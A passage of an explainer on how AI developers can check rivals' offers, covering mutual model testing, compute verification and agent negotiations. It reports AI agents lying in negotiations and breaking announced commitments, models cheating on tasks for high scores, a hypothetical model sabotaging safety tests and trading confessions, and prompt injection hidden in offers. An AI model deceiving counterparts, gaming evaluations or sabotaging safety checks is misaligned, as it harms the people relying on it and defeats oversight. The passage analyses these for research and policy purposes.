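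If the licence gives the developer 51% of the revenue, the start-up always gains by underreporting it, so the developer has to audit every report. The licence could instead set a fixed fee of $30 million and give the developer all the revenue whenever revenue is less than the fee. The developer would then need to audit only when the start-up says it can't pay the fee, which happens 30% of the time. Both licences bring in $25.5 million on average, but audits cost $5 million under the first and an average of $1.5 million under the second.

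Townsend's result suggests that a developer should concentrate on checking claims that would excuse the outsider from an obligation. During a pause, for example, the developer needs to check a rival's claim that a training run is exempt because it only repairs an existing product, but not a rival's admission that it has broken the pause.

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a listener who has time to check only one of a speaker's claims. Suppose a developer would like to score an investor from 0 to 1 on both its finances and its independence from competitors. All scores are equally likely, and the developer wants to accept only if the two add up to at least 1. If it always checks the finances and accepts a score of at least 1/2, it makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. If it instead lets the investor choose which score to have checked and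 requires at least 2/3, the error rate falls to about 17%. The standard has to be higher in this case because the investor will pick its stronger side.

In other cases the best rule is to check one of the outsider's claims at random. If an outsider makes five claims and one is false, a single random check finds the lie 20% of the time. That wouldn't deter the outsider in the inspection game, but checking two claims would, because it finds the lie 40% of the time.

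### What the checker gives away

A developer's questions show what it is worried about. If it asks a start-up ten questions about one dataset and none about anything else, the start-up can guess that the developer lacks this kind of data. The start-up can then raise its price or sell the information to a competitor. Asking every outsider the same long list of questions prevents this, though it wastes some time.

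Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied a more general version of the problem between 1965 and 1968 for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency was negotiating with the Soviet Union, and whatever the United States did with its secret information could show Soviet officials what it knew. Their reports later appeared as the book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

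Their simplest example can be applied to a developer monitoring a rival. Suppose the rival has a northern and a southern data centre, and the developer has an informant at one of them. The rival knows there is an informant but not where. Each month the rival does forbidden training at one site, and the developer asks about one site. The developer gains 1 if it asks about the informant's site in a month when the rival is training there. The rival sees which site the developer asks about but not what the developer finds.

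If the developer always asks about the informant's site, it has a 1/2 chance of success in the first month. The rival then knows where the informant is, moves its forbidden training to the other site, and is never caught again. If the developer instead picks a site at random every month, ignoring where its informant is, its chance is 1/4 each month. Over a year, it can expect 3 successes if it picks at random, compared with 0.5 if it always asks about the informant's site.

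If the developer had only one month, it should use what it knows. In other games that Aumann and Maschler analysed, the best policy is to act on the information only some of the time, so that the opponent learns only part of it. Similarly, a developer with a confidential source inside a rival should be careful about asking a question that only the source could have prompted.

### What the party being checked gives away

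The party being checked usually has more to lose. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. But evaluators may need some of the same information to judge the risk, so a company can have an honest reason to hide facts that a dishonest company would also hide.

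For arms control, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, designed a test that can confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. The owner secretly loads sets of neutron detectors with counts chosen so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If the object is real, the inspectors see only those equal totals and learn nothing else. If it's a fake, a pattern appears. The owner can't easily cheat, because the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the object and which to use on a warhead known to be real.

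An AI company could do something similar by putting its model on a sealed computer along with a competitor's test questions. The computer would output only a score, so the competitor wouldn't see the model and the company wouldn't see the questions. This works for a fixed test, but testers couldn't follow up on a strange answer, which is how they often find unexpected problems.

### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025

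In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results together on 27 August. They wanted to find problems their own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Each gave the other access through its API, the channel software uses to send requests to a model. They also relaxed some of the external safeguards, according to 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026).

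Both companies published findings that the other might have preferred to keep quiet. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more often than its own models did. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, although OpenAI's own reasoning models got more answers wrong.

This was a fairly safe exchange. The models were already on sale, so neither company learned about a future product, and either could repeat any test whose result it doubted. But each had to send its test questions through the other's servers, which could reveal how it tests.

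The exchange took place while the companies were arguing about ordinary access. In early August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools, compared Claude's coding and creative writing with its own models', and tested Claude's responses to prompts about self-harm and defamation. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' systems was standard in the industry. The same access serves both safety testing and competition. Anthropic could look at OpenAI's questions, but it couldn't tell from a coding question what OpenAI would do with the answer.

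### The later agreement

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed testing each other's models again, more formally. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of that report, the companies and their lawyers had worked earlier in the year to finalise a legally binding contract. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the draft excluded unreleased models.

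The accounts disagree about what happened next. SBS reported that both companies declined to comment, and that a person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether they had completed the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as ongoing. Ehsan's article for investors, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), quoted a podcast's claim that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Probably no contract took effect, since neither company has published results from one, but the evidence that they abandoned the deal is second-hand.

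They were still cooperating to some extent. Days before The Information's report, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that safety partnerships with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been active for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

Ehsan offers three possible reasons for the failure, but these are guesses, and he cites nobody who took part in the talks:

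- **Trade secrets.** A competitor that tests a model learns where it is weak. This is a good reason to keep unreleased models away from competitors, but the draft reportedly covered only models that were already on sale.
- **Copying.** A company can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent this, but it would have been hard to enforce, because a breach would be hard to discover.
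- **Liability.** If a competitor warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning can be used against it in court. That is plausible, but both companies had published such warnings about each other in 2025.

Antitrust law, which worried Amodei, is another possible reason. OpenAI may have been too busy after the Hugging Face attack. None of these explanations is confirmed, and sincere parties often fail to agree, so neither company should conclude much about the other's honesty from the failure.

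### How should a rival read Musk's proposal?

Musk has proposed a more ambitious version of mutual testing. In an interview published in July 2026, he suggested that leading companies hold a call every few weeks and give each other a week or two of early access to new models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that a competitor had found. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others already share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its members don't show each other unreleased models, though, and Musk's xAI hadn't joined.

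Under the plan Musk detailed in September, the companies would run each other's safety tests before every release, and a competitor could publicly call a release unsafe if the developer didn't fix a problem, 东方财富网 reported. Musk expected fear of lawsuits to make companies take such warnings seriously. He wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part too. He said his rivals hadn't accepted the idea, according to *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* in the Chilean newspaper La Tercera.

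A rival might first ask what Musk would gain if everyone kept the deal. His company would see the leading models a week or two early, and a company that is behind learns more from this than one that is ahead. He could also call the next model from OpenAI, his opponent in court, unsafe just before its release. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that, at the same event, he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking investors how many shares they wanted.

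The proposal would also expose Musk's own models to testing, which might reveal many problems. The security start-up Gray Swan later measured how often models cheat on a task to get a high score, and found rates of 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Letting rivals test Grok would be quite a risk for someone who only wanted to embarrass them, but Musk took no risk by proposing it, because nobody had agreed.

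Competitors would probably be good testers, since they have the skill and a strong reason to look for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate, like the security firm in Crawford and Sobel's model. A developer should therefore believe a competitor that reports no faults more readily than one that reports a fault, and it should ask competitors to report faults in a way that others can reproduce.

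A rival could answer Musk without deciding whether he is sincere. It could propose that every company give its tests to a neutral evaluator, which would run all of them on each new model before release. This would keep most of the benefit without giving competitors an early look at the model or the power to choose when to raise an alarm. The rival could also ask SpaceXAI to submit its own next model first. If Musk mainly wants safer models, he loses little by agreeing. The evaluator has to be independent, however. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the parent of Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

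Gray Swan's results also show that some checking can be done without a deal. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, as long as the seller doesn't cut off their access.

### Can anyone verify that a rival has stopped training?

Tests of a finished model don't reveal whether its developer is training another one. To find out, an auditor has to know what the developer's chips are doing. Researchers have made some progress on methods for checking this, mostly with treaties between countries in mind. The table shows what each method can establish and how it can fail.

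| What the auditor wants to know | How to check | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| How large is a data centre? | Satellite images of its cooling equipment, and power permits | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Where is a chip? | Time how long it takes to answer a signal | Needs the chip's cooperation |
| Is a declared chip doing forbidden training? | Examine its records, or monitor its network traffic and power use | Some training looks like ordinary use |
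| Which model is answering customers? | Rerun a sample of answers on a trusted copy | Someone neutral has to hold the copy |
| Are there secret sites? | Compare chips bought with chips declared, and protect whistleblowers | Resold and smuggled chips are hard to trace |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that responds within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Delaying the response can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that can help data centre operators see where their chips are, but installing it is optional.

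Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later examine a random sample of chips to check what they have been doing. Suppose a rival uses 1% of its declared chips for a secret run, and the records of any one of those chips would reveal it. Inspecting 100 random chips would find the run 63% of the time, and inspecting 300 would find it 95% of the time. The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips used for the run and hardly at all on how many chips the rival has, so this could work even for a very large company.

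Checking which model produced an answer used to be difficult, because running the same model twice can give slightly different results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter, Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) largely got around this by fixing the random choices a model makes as it writes. The method could detect a heavily compressed copy of a model from about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). When competitors test each other's models, it could show whether the model a company submitted is the one it sells.

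*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. It concluded that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that many of the technologies didn't exist yet or hadn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gave a more hopeful assessment, because inspectors who can physically enter a data centre can often make up for the missing technology.

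Even a willing company can be hard to inspect. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but also said that the risk of scaring developers away from future investigations had influenced how they edited their report. Auditors who depend on developers for future access may therefore be too gentle in their criticism.

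Reinforcement learning can be hard to tell apart from serving customers. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and its developer trains it to repeat what worked. Much of the computing goes into producing these attempts, and this looks a lot like answering customers. A rival could claim that its chips were only serving customers when they were also improving its next model. Auditors would need to see where the answers went, which would expose customers' data and the rival's methods.

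Secret data centres are probably the biggest worry for a developer that has received a letter proposing a six-month pause. In the earlier slowdown game, an auditor who caught 90% of cheats made it worthwhile to slow down if the rival was at least 30% likely to stop. Suppose the auditor catches 95% of cheating at declared sites, but 30% of cheats would use an undeclared site. The auditor then catches only about two thirds of cheats, and the developer should slow down only if the rival is at least 59% likely to stop. Before paying for better monitoring of the declared sites, the developer should ask who checked the list of sites and whether chip suppliers' sales records match it.

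## What changes when an AI system makes or answers the offer?

The letter proposing a six-month pause might come from an AI agent, a language-model system that can carry out tasks such as negotiating for the rival that runs it. The developer might also use a language model to judge the letter or draft a reply. In both cases, a company is still responsible for the deal and has money to lose. But an AI system could also offer a deal for itself, such as revealing its past sabotage in return for computing time, and then nobody else would be responsible for keeping the promise.

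Researchers often write that such systems lie, believe or want things. Here these words describe how the systems behave and don't imply that the systems have experiences.

### How honestly do AI agents bargain?

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Each seller had a minimum price and each buyer had a higher maximum, so a deal could always benefit both. Both agents sent a message and a price in each round, for up to six rounds. They traded at the midpoint of their two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's. The researchers varied which agents knew the other side's limit. They ran 80 negotiations under each arrangement for each of five models, with the same model on both sides.

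The table covers the negotiations in which only one agent knew both limits. GPT-5.2 scored that agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the gain | Informed buyer's share of the gain | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
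| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Game theory predicts that the better-informed side can take most of the gain, but it got less than half with every model. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $1.50 for some rice and a buyer would pay up to $2.50. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average results correspond to a price of about $1.79 when only the seller knew both limits, and $2.18 when only the buyer did. The informed agents misled the other side but still moved towards its opening demands. A developer that has discovered a supplier's lowest price therefore shouldn't assume that its agent will use that information well.

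Training for profit made the agents tougher and less honest. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for its own share of the gain. As a seller facing an untrained buyer, it raised prices by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer lost money. Trained agents' messages could stay bland while their prices became extreme. A developer that lets an agent buy things should enforce the maximum price with ordinary software, because instructing the agent may not be enough.

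OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since this experiment. The pattern appeared in five models from three companies, so it will probably carry over to some of the newer ones, but its size is hard to predict. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the informed seller's share rose while the informed buyer's share fell. The experiment also used cheap goods and agents with no memory of earlier deals, and one of the tested models served as the judge.

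The trained agents deceived without being told to, so a company that trains its agent to get good prices might end up with a dishonest one unintentionally. An agent's lie is therefore weaker evidence about the company than a manager's lie would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of sincere companies' human negotiators would make up a competing bid, and 40% of sham companies' would. Catching a negotiator doing this would lower the probability that the company is sincere from 60% to 27%. If the rates for AI agents were 60% and 80%, catching an agent would lower it only to 53%. The developer can recover some of the lost information by asking a senior manager at the company to confirm the agent's claim in writing.

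### Will an agent keep its word?

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promises directly, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Agents played each game in groups of five for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted, and nothing forced it to do what it had announced.

The same model could be reliable in one game and unreliable in another. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 62% of them in a game where somebody had to volunteer to give up some reward for the others. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already written over 90% of the breaches into their private plans, though a written plan may not reflect what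 produces a model's behaviour.

Agents that didn't do what they announced didn't always hurt anyone. In a game where diners split the bill, the Llama agents kept announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, which left them all better off. The GPT-5.2 agents did the reverse, and all ended up worse off.

When the researchers mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. A developer should therefore agree with an agent in advance on which messages count as commitments. The developer also shouldn't rely on the agent's record in a different kind of deal, since ten honest software purchases are weak evidence that the same agent will keep a promise about training.

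*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, warns of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. Sobel's patient enemy does the same. Reid and colleagues cite a 1982 theory paper for this risk, not tests of language models, so it is plausible but researchers may not yet have observed it. The experiment by Shi and colleagues doesn't show whether agents would behave this way, because its agents repeated the same game and never faced a sudden rise in stakes.

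An agent that has betrayed someone can come back under a new identity, which makes a good record less valuable. The framework recommends lasting identities for agents, human approval before any large or irreversible commitment, and a period in which either side can cancel. It also suggests cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show it has enough money without revealing its balance. A developer can avoid much of the problem by signing the contract with the company behind the agent, since that company has a reputation and can post a bond.

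### Can a model recognise a sham offer?

Some evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector that estimates what a proposal is worth to each side. Its estimates come from CICERO, an agent that Meta trained to play the game. For each proposal, the detector calculates three amounts:

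- **Bait:** what the recipient would gain by following the proposal instead of its own plan, if the proposer kept its word.
- **Switch:** how much worse off the recipient would be if it followed the proposal and the proposer betrayed it.
- **Edge:** what the proposer would gain from the recipient's cooperation while carrying out a different plan of its own.

In the earlier slowdown game, a developer that prefers restraint but plans to race gets 100 by slowing and 50 by racing if its rival slows, so the bait is 50. If the developer slows and the rival races, the developer gets −200 instead of 100, so the switch is 300. The edge is 150 for a rival that would rather defect and 50 for one that prefers restraint.

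The detector combines these amounts with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of their own messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which had no explicit move for it to evaluate. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that the researchers asked to judge the messages directly, caught more than half of the lies but wrongly flagged 412 truthful messages. In a second set of games, which included CICERO as a player, people checked the detector's flags against the players' later moves and confirmed 73% of the flags.

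Suppose the developer had a detector that worked as well on business offers as this one did in the first test. If the detector didn't flag an offer that was 60% likely to be sincere, that probability would rise to about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold from Coleman's rule. A flag would lower it to less than 1%, although that figure depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from a single message. The developer could therefore have good reason to refuse a flagged offer, but would rarely have good reason to accept an offer just because it wasn't flagged.

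Such a detector would be hard to build for business offers. In Diplomacy all the players want territory, so a program can estimate what a move is worth to any of them. But the developer doesn't know whether its rival's edge is 150 or 50, and that is the main thing it wants to find out. The researchers didn't test newer language models, and Llama 3.1-8B's poor result is weak evidence of what a much larger model could do. A newer model might interpret an offer more accurately, but it still wouldn't have the rival's payoffs. The developer can at least estimate the bait and the switch from its own payoffs, and it can refuse to consider an offer that is too vague to allow those estimates.

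Using a model to read or answer offers also gives outsiders new ways to manipulate the developer. An offer could contain hidden instructions for the model that reads it. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They also report that agents often reveal information they've been told to keep private, for example while justifying a decision. If the developer also sells access to the model it uses, an outsider could buy access and test different wordings of the offer until the model approved one. It seems safer to have the model list missing facts and unusual terms and leave the decision to a person.

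### An offer from the AI system itself

Offers that AI systems make on their own behalf are still mostly hypothetical. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small group of researchers who think developers should prepare for them. In their scenario, a model whose aims differ from its developer's might admit to tampering with safety tests in return for money or computing time. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a system with no cooperative way to pursue its aims has only uncooperative ones.

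A developer would have trouble believing an AI system that made or answered an offer. The developer can use a chip supplier's accounts to estimate what the supplier wants, but an AI system may act as if it had different aims under different prompts. The developer therefore can't work out what the system would gain by cheating, or how large a penalty would deter it.

The system also has little to forfeit. It can't legally own property, so it can't post a bond in its own name, and a court can't make it pay damages. Any money or computing time it receives will probably be in an account or on a machine that people control.

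It's also unclear who is making the promise. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a deal with one copy might not bind the others. More training might give a later version different aims, and punishing that version may not matter to the one that made the promise.

A delayed payment can partly replace the missing bond. If the developer promises to pay *W* only after the system has done its part, a system that it catches cheating loses the payment. The earlier formula for a bond therefore applies, with *D* as the system's gain from cheating and *q* as the chance that the developer discovers it:

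*W* > *D*/*q*.

If cheating is worth $1 million to the system and the developer would discover it half the time, the payment has to be more than $2 million. If the developer would discover it only 1% of the time, the payment has to be more than $100 million.

The developer should therefore buy things it can check quickly. If a model says that it hid a flaw in a particular file, an engineer can inspect the file. It's much harder to tell whether a model has done its best on a piece of research. If a model promises never to seize power, the developer might discover a breach only when it is too late to withhold payment.

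### Can better terms make up for low credibility?

Some supporters of such deals argue that generous terms can partly make up for a lack of trust. Coleman's rule supports this up to a point. If the possible loss is 200, raising the possible gain from 100 to 1,800 lowers the required chance that the other side will keep its word from two thirds to 10%.

Like Pascal's mugger, though, a deceiver can promise 1,800 as easily as 100, and a more capable deceiver can make the promise sound more plausible. If the larger promise lowered the probability that the offer was sincere from 30% to 5%, the developer would still lose 100 on average by accepting.

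Terms that reduce the developer's possible loss are more useful than large promises. If the system hands over its evidence before the developer pays anything, a sham offer might cost the developer only 20. If a sincere offer would gain it 100, the developer could then accept if the offer was more than about 17% likely to be sincere. A deceiver would have to produce evidence, which it can't do with words alone. But it could still admit to a minor piece of sabotage to distract from a worse one, so the developer shouldn't assume that a true confession is complete.

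Paying models for confessions could also encourage them to scheme. Transformer points out that if a developer offered $5,000 for every piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

### Why would an AI system trust a developer?

Developers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave, often without telling them. Transformer compares this to the boy who cried wolf. If 99 out of 100 offers that a model receives are tests and it can't tell which, it should assign each offer a 1% chance of being real.

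This raises the price of a deal. If the system assigns probability *r* to the developer paying, the payment has to be more than *D*/(*qr*). In the example above, if *r* is 1%, the minimum rises from $2 million to $200 million, and a promise that large would be even less credible to the system.

Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of misleading the experimenters. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to raise the objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of its models. Claude 3 Opus is an old model, and objecting to a task is a much smaller step than confessing to sabotage,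 so the result may not apply to the deals that matter most.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops a proposal by Lukas Finnveden for making a developer's word more credible. The developer would reserve a pair of text markers for statements that it guarantees are honest. Only designated staff could use them, and the developer would remove the markers from customers' messages. An officer would review every use and publish a quarterly report. The developer could still test some models with false statements between the markers, but only after training those models not to rely on the markers.

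Outside the markers, the company could still run deceptive tests, but it couldn't make a false offer of cooperation to a model that didn't know about the honesty policy. It would also keep deployed models and records of the tests that deceived them, so that it could compensate the models later. The draft states only an intention to compensate them, because Forethought hasn't worked out the details.

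The policy would rule out some safety research in which developers pretend to offer a model a deal to find out whether it is hiding something. Forethought acknowledges this drawback and isn't sure that its draft strikes the right balance.

A model would also have reason to doubt the policy. The developer chooses what the model reads during training, so a dishonest developer could invent both the policy and a record of keeping it. Forethought thinks that advanced models may be able to tell real public discussion from fake discussion. Even a genuine record might not be enough, since a developer could use the markers honestly for years and then lie once to get a valuable confession. Forethought mentions a variant in which a contract makes the company pay a penalty for violations. This would help if someone outside the company could enforce the contract.

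A developer can avoid some of these doubts by paying immediately in a form that it can't take back, such as a donation. It then risks getting nothing in return, so it should start with small amounts. It should also promise only what it controls, such as money or computing time. It can't promise an AI system the right to own property, because only a legislature can grant that.

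## How do the costs of the four replies compare?

Suppose an investor offers to pay for a developer's new data centre. If the investor is sincere, the developer will gain $100 million. If the offer is a sham, the investor will study the plans and pull out halfway through construction, and the developer will lose $200 million. The developer thinks the investor is 60% likely to be sincere. These numbers are invented, but they let us compare the four replies in dollars.

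The developer could check first by hiring investigators for $10 million and accepting only if they clear the investor. The investigators are wrong 10% of the time, whether the investor is sincere or a sham. Or the developer could offer to sign only after the investor pays a large deposit into escrow. Arranging the escrow costs $5 million, and 70% of sincere investors and 10% of shams agree to it. For simplicity, assume that engaging always leads to a deal, and that a sham does the full $200 million of damage whenever the developer signs.

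| Reply ($ million) | Average gain from sincere investors | Average loss to shams | Cost of the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 200 = 80 | 0 | −20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54 | 0.4 × 0.1 × 200 = 8 | 10 | 36 |
| Conditional reply | 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 42 | 0.4 × 0.1 × 200 = 8 | 5 | 29 |

The check and the conditional reply stop the same share of sham offers, but the check loses fewer sincere deals. Keeping those deals is worth $12 million on average, more than the extra $5 million the check costs.

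The example slightly overstates the cost of the conditional reply, because the developer could probably keep the deposit if the investor pulled out. If keeping it reduced the loss from a sham offer to less than $25 million, the conditional reply would cost less than the check.

### Where the answer changes

Let *p* be the probability that the investor is sincere. Engaging is worth 300*p* − 200, and the conditional reply is worth 90*p* − 25. The check is worth

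100 × 0.9*p* − 200 × 0.1(1 − *p*) − 10 = 110*p* − 30.

This is above zero when *p* is more than 30/110, or about 27%. Engaging is better than the check when *p* is above 170/190, or about 89%. The conditional reply is better than the check only when *p* is below 25%, and refusing is then better than either.

If the investigators charge $20 million, the check is worth only $26 million at the original 60%, and the conditional reply is the best option at $29 million.

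| Reply | Best if the check costs $10 million | Best if the check costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | *p* below 27% | *p* below 28% |
| Conditional reply | Never | 28% to 75% |
| Check first | 27% to 89% | 75% to 84% |
| Engage | Above 89% | Above 84% |

The expensive check is still best between 75% and 84%. When most investors are sincere, the conditional reply is costly mainly because it drives some of them away.

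The investigators' error rate matters too, and the developer probably knows it less well than their fee. At the original 60% and the $10 million fee, the check is worse than the conditional reply if the investigators are wrong more than 15% of the time, and worse than refusing if they're wrong more than 36% of the time. A sham investor that expects an investigation will prepare for it, so the error rate may be higher than the investigators' past record suggests.

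### What the example leaves out

The example ignores several costs that could matter as much as the fees.

| Cost | Engage | Refuse | Check first | Conditional reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a sham that the developer turns away | None | Yes | Yes, if the check exposes it | Yes, if it rejects the terms |
| Secrets disclosed | Most | Almost none | What the questions reveal, and more if talks continue meanwhile | What the terms reveal |
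| Lost time | The length of the talks | Little | Weeks or months | Until the reply deadline |
| Offence to a sincere outsider | None | It may not come back | Some may walk away | Some reject the terms |
| More shams in future | Many | None, unless they profit from refusal | Few, if the check is hard to pass | Few, if the terms are costly for them |

Disclosing secrets during the check can change which reply is best. Suppose the investor insists on seeing the plans while the investigators are working, and a sham investor can use them to do $50 million of damage even if the developer then turns it away. There is a 36% chance (0.4 × 0.9) that the offer is a sham and the check catches it, so the disclosure costs $18 million on average and halves the value of the check to $18 million. The conditional reply is still worth $29 million, provided that the developer shows nobody the plans until the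 deposit arrives, so it becomes the best reply. It beats the check once the damage exceeds about $19 million, and above $100 million the check is worse than refusing. The developer can avoid the problem by withholding the plans until the investigators have reported.

Sincere investors may also take offence at an investigation and walk away. The example assumes that none of them would, although it allows 30% of them to reject the deposit. If more than about 13% walked away, the conditional reply would be better than investigating. It would also be better if the delay cost the developer more than $7 million.

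Counting harm from shams that the developer turns away changes the comparison less. OpenAI still had to pay for legal and financial advice on Musk's bid after refusing it. If each sham it turned away cost the developer $30 million, refusing would be worth −$12 million, the conditional reply about $18 million and the check about $25 million. The order of the replies stays the same because all three turn away nearly every sham.

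If engaging with offers attracts more shams, each extra one costs $200 million for a developer that always engages, $30 million for one that uses the check (the fee plus a one-in-ten chance of losing $200 million), and $25 million for one that gives the conditional reply. There may not be many extra shams, though, because this check gives a sham outsider only a 10% chance of success, and in the earlier example of deterrence by refusal, it needed at least 20% to break even.

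### How much should a developer pay for a check?

In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, asked how much a construction company should pay to learn its competitors' lowest bid before making its own. His answer was the difference between what the company could expect to earn with the information and without it, if it made the best decision in each case. This difference is called the value of information.

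*Value of Information*, a university lecture by Gross, compares a source that is always right to a clairvoyant. A clairvoyant would let the developer accept every sincere investor and refuse every sham, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = $60 million on average. Without information, the developer's best choice between engaging and refusing is to refuse, which is worth nothing. The developer should therefore never pay more than $60 million to find out whether the investor is sincere. The investigators make mistakes, so their report is worth only $46 million before their fee.

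The developer should pay the investigators even less if it can use the conditional reply instead. That reply is worth $29 million, so the investigators add only $46 million − $29 million = $17 million. The developer should therefore hire them for $10 million but not for $20 million.

The next table leaves out the conditional reply again and shows how the value of information depends on the prior.

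| Probability of sincerity | Most to pay a clairvoyant ($ million) | Most to pay the investigators ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40 | 24 |
| 67% | 67 | 53 |
| 80% | 40 | 28 |
| 95% | 10 | 0 |

Information is most valuable when the developer's probability is close to Coleman's two-thirds threshold. If the probability starts at 95%, an unfavourable report would lower it only to 68%, and if it starts at 10%, a favourable one would raise it only to 50%. Neither report would move it across the threshold, so neither is worth getting.

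Information can also go out of date. Proof in January that an investor has the money is much less useful in June. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a report from Howard's research programme at Stanford, examines this problem.

Someone making a decision alone can always ignore free information, so having it can't make the decision worse on average. This isn't true when other people react to what the decision maker knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows that in almost any game, some extra information can leave a player worse off.

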